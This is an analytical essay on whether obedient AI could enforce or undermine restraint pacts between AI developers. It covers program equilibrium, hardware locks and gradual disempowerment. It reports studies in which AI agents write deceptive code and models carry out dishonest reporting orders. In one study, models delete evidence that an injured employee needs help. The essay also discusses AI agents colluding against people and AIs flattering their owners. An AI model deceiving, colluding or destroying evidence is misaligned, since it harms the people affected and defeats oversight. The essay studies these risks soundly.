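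Suppose both owners submit the same program, which restrains if the other owner's program is identical and defects otherwise. Both programs then restrain, and each owner earns 10. An owner who submits a different program faces a rival that defects, and earns at most 4. Neither owner gains by switching, even if they never deal with each other again, so the discount factor no longer matters. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program back to papers from the 1980s.

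The rule is very brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program would make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two companies that wrote such programs independently would almost certainly end up with different text, so their programs would defect against each other.

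*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) bases cooperation on proof instead of identical text. In the simplest version, a program restrains if it can prove that the other will restrain, and otherwise defects. Two such programs both restrain if they search long enough for a proof, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It says that if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here, a proof that both programs restrain would cause both to restrain, so such a proof exists. Such a program also never restrains against one that defects.

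But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that people may be unable to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do, and favor programs that run a copy of the other program to see what it does. If each program always ran the other, the simulations would never end. Caspar Oesterheld solved this by having the program choose restraint unconditionally a small fraction of the time, and otherwise run the other program and copy its choice. If the fraction is 5 percent, two such programs stop after 19 nested simulations on average, and both choose restraint. A rival that always defects would earn 16 one time in twenty and 4 otherwise, an average of 4.6.

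With three parties, each program simulates two others, and each of those simulations starts two more, so the process may never finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which fix in advance how deep the simulations go. Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot sustain every agreement that Tennenholtz's programs can.

Competitors would rarely show each other everything. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of partial information using eight simple programs. They varied how much information each program had about its opponent, from none (0) to the opponent's exact identity (1). A program showed restraint only if this information made it likely enough that its opponent was one it would show restraint toward.

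When programs required 80 percent confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full restraint became an equilibrium, and it took over in every simulated population where more profitable programs spread. Programs that required only 50 percent confidence needed a transparency of 0.14 or 0.07, depending on how the researchers measured similarity, while those that required certainty needed full transparency.

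These figures describe eight toy programs, so a company cannot use them to decide how much of its own AI to reveal. They also depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full restraint, but not through a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues present their result partly as a warning, because AI agents that are supposed to check one another could use the same transparency to collude against people.

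Language models can already read such programs fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 percent when every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models would probably do better, but these programs were short and nobody had written them to fool a reader.

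In a further experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play for them and could revise those programs after each of ten rounds. Agents told to deceive sometimes wrote code meant to mislead the opponent, but gained only moderately from it. All the agents relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first round, and later responded more to what the opponent had done. When successful types of agent spread through a simulated population, cooperative agents could persist in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a more complicated game, agents that simply maximized their own score came to dominate the population.

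### A promise the owner can withdraw

Program equilibrium requires that the program one party reads is the program the other party runs. An obedient AI does not guarantee this, because it follows its owner's latest instructions. The owner can show rivals a cooperative program and later order the AI to defect. If the rival still restrains itself, the owner earns 16. Since both owners can do this, both expect it, and they face the ordinary prisoner's dilemma again.

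The same problem affects economist Bruno Salcedo's 2015 argument that well-designed pricing algorithms will inevitably collude. Calvano and colleagues object that his argument assumes each algorithm can decode the others while they stay unchanged.

An AI's promise is binding only if its owner gives up the power to change the AI and others can verify this. Without that proof, rivals have no more reason to trust the promise than before. Inspecting the AI is not enough if the owner keeps that power, because the owner can change the AI after the inspection.

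An imperfect lock can still enforce an agreement. Suppose an owner tries to replace its program after the inspection and succeeds with probability s. If the attempt fails, the rival notices and defects, and the owner earns 4. The owner's expected payoff is 16s + 4(1 − s), which exceeds the 10 it would earn by keeping the agreement only if s is above 0.5. But if success also brings a lasting gain worth 48, the attempt is worthwhile once s exceeds 0.1. A lock strong enough for a pricing agreement may therefore be much too weak for an agreement about developing AI.

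A locked AI is also obedient in a narrower sense, because it follows an earlier instruction and refuses a later one. Owners may have legitimate reasons to dislike this, since they might discover a mistake in the rules or need to respond to someone outside the pact.

Experiments with language models show how much difference binding commitments can make. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) argues that nothing holds an AI agent to its promises, partly because people can start and end agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to protect. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies by having six models play four games in which each player gains by defecting. They told each model to maximize its own points. The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved.

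| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| A single game with no remedy | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a full record of past play | 23% |
| New partners each round, with a simpler record | 32% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for everyone who delegates to it | 70% |
| A contract with payments that depend on each player's actions | 80% |

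In the two most successful arrangements, the experiment's software enforced the commitment and no player could cancel it. Real owners would first have to create such enforcement. Repetition needed no enforcement, and it worked much better once the weaker models were gone. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the best-scoring models, repetition, mediators and contracts all achieved at least 99 percent of the possible gain. Capable agents may therefore not need binding promises if they expect to keep dealing with each other and can see what the others do.

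### Locking the promise into hardware

Even an AI that could not break a promise would not stop its owner from using a different AI. An agreement to limit AI development would therefore have to cover the computers that could train or run another AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposed security processor that would sit alongside each AI chip. The paper is mainly about agreements between states, but companies could in principle use the same technology.

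In a verification agreement, the processor would report what the chip had computed, and the other parties would retaliate if its owner broke the rules. This would serve the same purpose as the embedded evaluators that AI companies have proposed, but each owner could still defect. In a ruleset agreement, the chip would block forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size that had not passed safety tests. It would accept new rules only if all the parties, or a large fraction of them, had signed the change cryptographically. No owner could then revoke the rules alone, as it could revoke its instructions to an obedient AI.

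Such a system would create new opportunities to cheat, several of which Aarne and Petrie describe.

- **Old rules.** An owner might install stricter rules, prove it, and then go back to the old ones. Chips could block this, but an owner could still delay the update until its rivals had installed theirs.
- **Expired rules.** Chips could shut down unless they received regular updates. But then a party whose signature was essential could threaten to shut down everyone's chips. If any one party could extend the old rules, it might do so secretly for its own chips.
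- **Missing chips.** An owner might say that some chips were lost in transit when they were really in a secret data center.
- **Faulty chips.** If inspectors test one chip in every thousand, they have only a 63 percent chance of testing any of 1,000 chips that someone has tampered with.

The rules also have to be about something a chip can measure. A chip can count calculations, but it often cannot determine whether someone will use the results to do harm.

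A verification agreement could collapse very fast, because every party keeps powerful chips that it can turn to forbidden work as soon as the agreement breaks down. A ruleset prevents this, but a party that secretly found a way around it would have a larger advantage, because its rivals' chips would still obey the rules.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two parties would keep such an agreement. They give continued cooperation a value of 1 and assume that losing the race and a catastrophe are each worth 0. If W is the value of winning, c the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first defector wins a race that does not, the agreement is stable when

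W × (1 − c) × p < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 percent. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection could keep that chance well below 74 percent, because the other party would soon join the race.

The result depends heavily on the value of winning, as they acknowledge. If a company valued dominance at three times its present position, it would defect even if quick detection removed the advantage of starting first and left it only an even chance of winning. The expected value of racing would still be 3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.35 times the value of its present position.

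### False alarms

An AI that retaliates immediately will also do so when it is wrong about someone cheating. This can harm a pact even though nobody has cheated, as in the price wars in Green and Porter's model.

Suppose two AIs each check the other once a day, and each check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly reporting a defection. If one false report ends the pact permanently, and the errors are independent, the pact has a 48 percent chance of lasting a year. If the AIs check every hour with the same error rate, the pact has an even chance of ending within about two weeks. Checking more often can therefore make a pact less stable unless the error rate per check also falls.

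Milder retaliation reduces the harm from a false report but does not eliminate it. If both AIs play tit for tat, one false report makes them take turns defecting. Each owner then alternates between earning 16 and 1, an average of 8.5 instead of 10, and a further mistake can leave both earning 4.

The programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment learned to punish defection briefly and then return to high prices. They never learned permanent retaliation, which would have trapped both in a price war, since each tried random prices while learning and would eventually have defected by accident. The German stations' behavior is less reassuring. They became quicker to match price cuts but no more likely to follow price increases, so a mistaken cut might spread faster than its correction.

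An AI could also wait for a second reading before retaliating. If the errors are independent, this reduces the chance of a false alarm from one in a thousand to one in a million, and a pact with hourly checks would have less than a 2 percent chance of ending by mistake in a year. Waiting lengthens the lag to two periods and raises the required discount factor to 0.71, which almost any firm would meet if a period is an hour. A second reading adds little if both readings rely on the same faulty sensor or misleading data.

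The owners could also require the AI to ask for an explanation before retaliating, as the sugar refiners did at their weekly meetings. Even a few days' delay would do sellers little harm, but it could harm AI developers much more if a rival might use those days to copy a stolen model or gain a lead that later retaliation could not reverse.

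## When owners order their AI to defect

An obedient AI would help its owner break an agreement as readily as it would help enforce one. If the owner decides that restraint is no longer worthwhile and orders the AI to defect, the AI will not refuse or warn the other members. Pessimists expect competition to push owners toward defecting even if every AI does exactly what its owner intends.

### The argument for pessimism

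The argument has four premises.

1. Obedience removes conflict between an AI and its owner, but not between one owner and another.
2. Restraint costs something.
3. Owners who restrain themselves less gain resources and market share at the expense of those who restrain themselves more.
4. Owners who foresee this give up restraint early, before they lose ground.

If all four are true, a pact between owners will collapse, perhaps before competition has hurt any of them.

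An obedient AI has no aims except its owner's, so by definition it doesn't end the rivalry between owners. Members of a self-restraint pact also give something up by definition, but the amount varies. The members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance seem to have given up very little business.

There is evidence that less restrained competitors gain ground. Chinese producers took almost half the world market for vitamin B6 within about two years while a cartel was holding its price up. But restrained firms can also lose ground slowly. If two firms start at the same size, and the restrained one grows by 7 percent a year while the other grows by 10 percent, the unrestrained firm will be about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. That gap is serious, but the restrained firm will have had two decades to respond.

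The claim that foresight ends restraint early is mostly inference. It relies on the same backward reasoning as the argument about a known last period, but in experiments, people who knew which round was last still cooperated for much of the game. Foresight can also keep a member in a pact if the member sees that leaving would lead others to leave.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well largely because they needed people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces people, that need shrinks, and people lose influence even if no AI tries to seize power.

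"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that companies that keep strict human oversight will be at a significant disadvantage against companies that hand over substantial control to AI, and that those that resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually be displaced by those that do not. It argues that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions does not solve the problem, because society as a whole can drift away from what people want while every AI does its own task correctly. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of the profit on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes collective restraint harder.

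The argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons. For example, Kulveit and colleagues note that states funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them. This supports the general idea that institutions neglect people they do not need. But it offers little evidence of how much business a company would lose by keeping human oversight, which heavily affects whether a pact survives.

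*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. An agreement to slow AI development would interrupt that progress if it held, so these scenarios cannot show that such an agreement would fail.

### Would the owners see it coming?

Tom Davidson doubts that leaders would compete until they lost control themselves. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, he observes that only a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. If their AIs were aligned, those AIs could truthfully warn them that they were heading for disaster. The leaders would also deal with one another many times, so they could sustain cooperation as players can in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and AI could help them negotiate. Because the harm would arrive gradually, they would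 have time to respond.

Davidson thinks a small elite keeping control while everyone else loses it is more likely than all people losing power despite aligned AI. He guesses that the first outcome, or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, is ten times as likely as the second.

He also argues that an owner can benefit from an AI's decisions without approving them. The owner could let the AI earn as much as possible without oversight and still decide how to spend the profit. If that is right, owners might abandon an agreement on human oversight without losing anything they care about. Employees, customers and neighbors who had relied on a person checking the AI's work would bear the loss. Owners have a reason to bargain when they foresee harm to themselves, but they may carry on if the harm is to other people.

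Kulveit replied in a comment on Davidson's post that AIs in a company or government would serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge, who often serves the institution too. Davidson asked why the people in charge would not notice this and change the AIs' goals. An AI's owner can be a corporation, and obeying it might mean continuing to pursue growth when most of the people running the corporation would prefer to stop.

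Davidson's original post also argues against his own view as strongly as he could. With about 20 frontier companies and several rival groups of countries, hundreds of people might have to agree. Many of them might prefer AIs that flatter them to AIs that tell them the truth, and companies would sell them the flattering ones. Two countries might also be unable to check each other's AIs, because neither would let the other's unverified AI inspect its code and training data. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought such an outcome unlikely.

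Even owners who agree about the danger have to decide how much each will give up. Failed bargaining ended about a quarter of the cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's case histories, although the members knew that collusion was profitable. AI may make such bargaining easier. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many harms through private deals if bargaining cost little. He imagines the AI agents of 10,000 residents instantly forming a coalition and naming the price at which they would accept a factory's pollution. *The Coasean Singularity?* also predicts that AI agents will greatly reduce the cost of making deals, mainly in consumer markets.

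Easier bargaining helps members reach an agreement, but a member can still break it afterward. Krier suggests enforcing deals through reputation systems and automated escrow, in which a third party holds money until each side has done its part. But he concedes that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit that power. The owner of an obedient AI has the same problem unless the owner can give up the power to change the AI's orders.

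### Ten firms and a human signature

Suppose ten equal firms agree that a person must approve every major decision, although their AIs could act alone at lower cost. Approval costs each firm 1 a year, which it passes on to customers because its rivals bear the same cost. Each firm earns 10 a year while the pact lasts. If the pact collapses, each earns 8, because competition forces firms to pass the savings on to customers and the public trusts the industry less.

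A firm that secretly drops human approval saves 1 a year and wins business worth another 2 by deciding faster and charging less. It earns 13 a year instead of 10 until the others notice and the pact ends permanently. If they notice after a year, the defector has gained 3 but loses 2 in every later year. At a discount factor of 0.9, those losses have a present value of 18, which far exceeds the gain, so the pact holds easily.

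The table changes one condition at a time. It assumes that a defector wins business in proportion to the cost it saves, and that members can win customers back from outsiders by dropping human approval too.

| Condition | Original case | The pact breaks when |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of human approval | 1 a year | The cost exceeds 6 a year |
| Time before others notice cheating | 1 year | Cheating goes unnoticed for 5 years |
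| Outsiders without human approval, each taking 0.5 a year from every member | None | A fourth outsider enters |
| Lasting lead that a defector keeps after the pact ends | None | The lead is worth more than 15, or one and a half years' profit |

The exact thresholds come from invented numbers, but the example shows how the conditions interact. If approval costs 2 a year instead of 1, the pact breaks even if cheating goes unnoticed for only three years. The cost gap will probably widen over time, because AI gets faster and human reviewers do not. Members could respond by requiring approval for fewer decisions, but that would weaken the rule they set out to protect.

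Cheating on this promise would also be hard to detect. A person who approves 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each one. The firm could show its rivals a signature on every decision even if nobody had really considered any of them. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes and how much money AI spends without supervision. Members of a pact could exchange these kinds of figures, much as cartels exchanged sales data, but they would have to agree on what counts as a human decision.

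Obedient AI could help members notice cheating sooner. It would help much less against new firms that never joined the pact, or against a defector that had already secured a lead. With four outsiders, members earn 8 whether or not the pact survives, so threatening to end it does not deter members from defecting.

Truthful AI advisers would help this pact only in some cases. In the original case, they could tell all ten firms that keeping the pact pays, and each firm would have good reason to expect the others to follow that advice. If approval cost 7 a year, the advisers would tell each firm that it would earn more by defecting.

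Accurate forecasts could end a pact that would otherwise have lasted for years. If every adviser predicts that the fourth outsider will arrive in year six, the firms know that year five will be the pact's last, and by backward induction they defect from the first year. But firms with that forecast could also try to change the outcome, for example through a law requiring human approval at every firm, including new ones. Davidson's confidence in coordination rests partly on governments being able to regulate companies.

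### Fewer people who can refuse or talk

A company that secretly breaks an agreement usually needs employees to help, and any of them might refuse, leak the plan or testify. Suppose a breach requires 50 people, each with an independent 2 percent chance of exposing it in any year. The chance of exposure is then about 64 percent a year, and the average wait is a little over a year and a half. If obedient AI reduces the number of people to three, the yearly chance falls to about 6 percent and the average wait rises to 17 years. In the ten-firm example, a five-year delay was enough to break the pact.

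Human insiders are an unreliable check on defection. Several scientists knew something of He Jiankui's plans to edit embryos and raised no public alarm. But many cartels ended when a member confessed to the authorities, and such confessions depend on people who know what happened.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. They contrast this with an AI under the government's control, which would not challenge its authority out of personal conviction. This is one reason researchers worry that a small group could use AI to seize power, a danger Davidson considers more serious than gradual disempowerment. Extending this argument to companies is an inference, because nobody has compared how often pacts survive in firms with many human insiders and in firms with few.

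There is better evidence that AI models carry out dishonest orders that people refuse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), some participants instructed an agent to report die rolls, with higher reports earning more money. In another task, the agent reported income, and the tax on it went to the Red Cross. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, human agents complied about 25 to 40 percent of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Four AI models complied about 60 to 95 percent of the time.

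Köbis and colleagues tested models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most. This does little to protect a pact, because an owner who wants to defect can leave the ban out.

An owner may be able to get an AI to defect without ordering it to. In the die-roll task, 95 percent of people who reported their own rolls were honest. When people instead set a simple program's goal on a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15 percent chose full accuracy. A chief executive could tell an AI to maximize profit, say nothing about the pact, and later deny having ordered a breach.

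*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested a more extreme case. Sixteen models acted as an agent monitoring messages at a fictional company, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee found evidence of fraud and went to confront the chief executive. The employee, injured and trapped in the basement, then sent a message asking for help. The chief executive told the agent that the employee had been "taken care of... permanently" and ordered it to delete the employee's messages.

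The models deleted evidence in about two-thirds of the 160 runs. Twelve of the sixteen did so in at least half of their ten runs, and the other four never did. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. This was a single artificial scenario, and some models may have recognized it as a test, but the differences between models suggest that whether an AI follows such an order depends on how its developer trained it.

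### Logs and built-in refusal

An AI may leave a clearer record than a human employee would, because an owner can give an employee an illegal order in person but normally has to enter an AI's instructions into a computer. Köbis and colleagues mention this as a reason that delegation to machines might increase dishonesty less than they fear. But the record is useful only if the owner cannot erase it, and in Rivasseau's scenario the owner ordered it erased. A pact could require each member to send copies of its AI's logs to an outside auditor.

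Developers could also build AIs that refuse unlawful orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. The proposal follows agency law, which assumes that human agents have an independent duty to obey the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that an AI designed to respect the law for its own sake would comply even without the threat of a penalty.

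A law-following AI puts the law above its owner's wishes, so it would restore part of the check that human employees provide, particularly against fraud and price fixing. But breaking a voluntary pact is usually legal, so the AI would normally carry out an order to defect. It might even refuse to help keep the pact. If a court held that competitors had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow their research, the AI would have to stop monitoring and enforcing that agreement. Law-following AI would therefore help most with agreements that a government had approved or written into law.

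An AI could also report wrongdoing. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes strict rules to keep AIs from reporting people at random. An AI would normally report first to the company's own compliance staff. If the company failed to act, the matter could go to an independent auditor and then a regulator. In urgent cases the AI could skip the first step. Someone would have to verify each report, and the rules would need to guard against false reports and manipulation.

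Members of a pact could adapt this design by having each firm's AI report breaches to a common auditor. Slavkovik and colleagues explain that companies might resist because reporting systems cost money, reveal information that companies would prefer to keep private, and give attackers a new way to extract secrets. Pact members would have a further reason to resist, since each would gain if its rivals' AIs reported breaches and its own did not.

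Owners may also avoid AIs that refuse or report orders to defect. Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent based on its past die-roll reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. In the theoretical model in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), people choose AIs to act for them. A moral AI can increase cooperation at first, then make cooperative preferences rarer in the population until fewer people want such an AI.

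Developers face the same pressure if customers will pay more for an AI that does whatever they ask. If only one developer builds its AI to refuse orders to defect, it may lose those customers to another. If all the leading developers did this, an owner who wanted to defect would have to use a weaker AI or rely on people again. But the developers would need an agreement of their own, unless a law required them all to build in the refusal.
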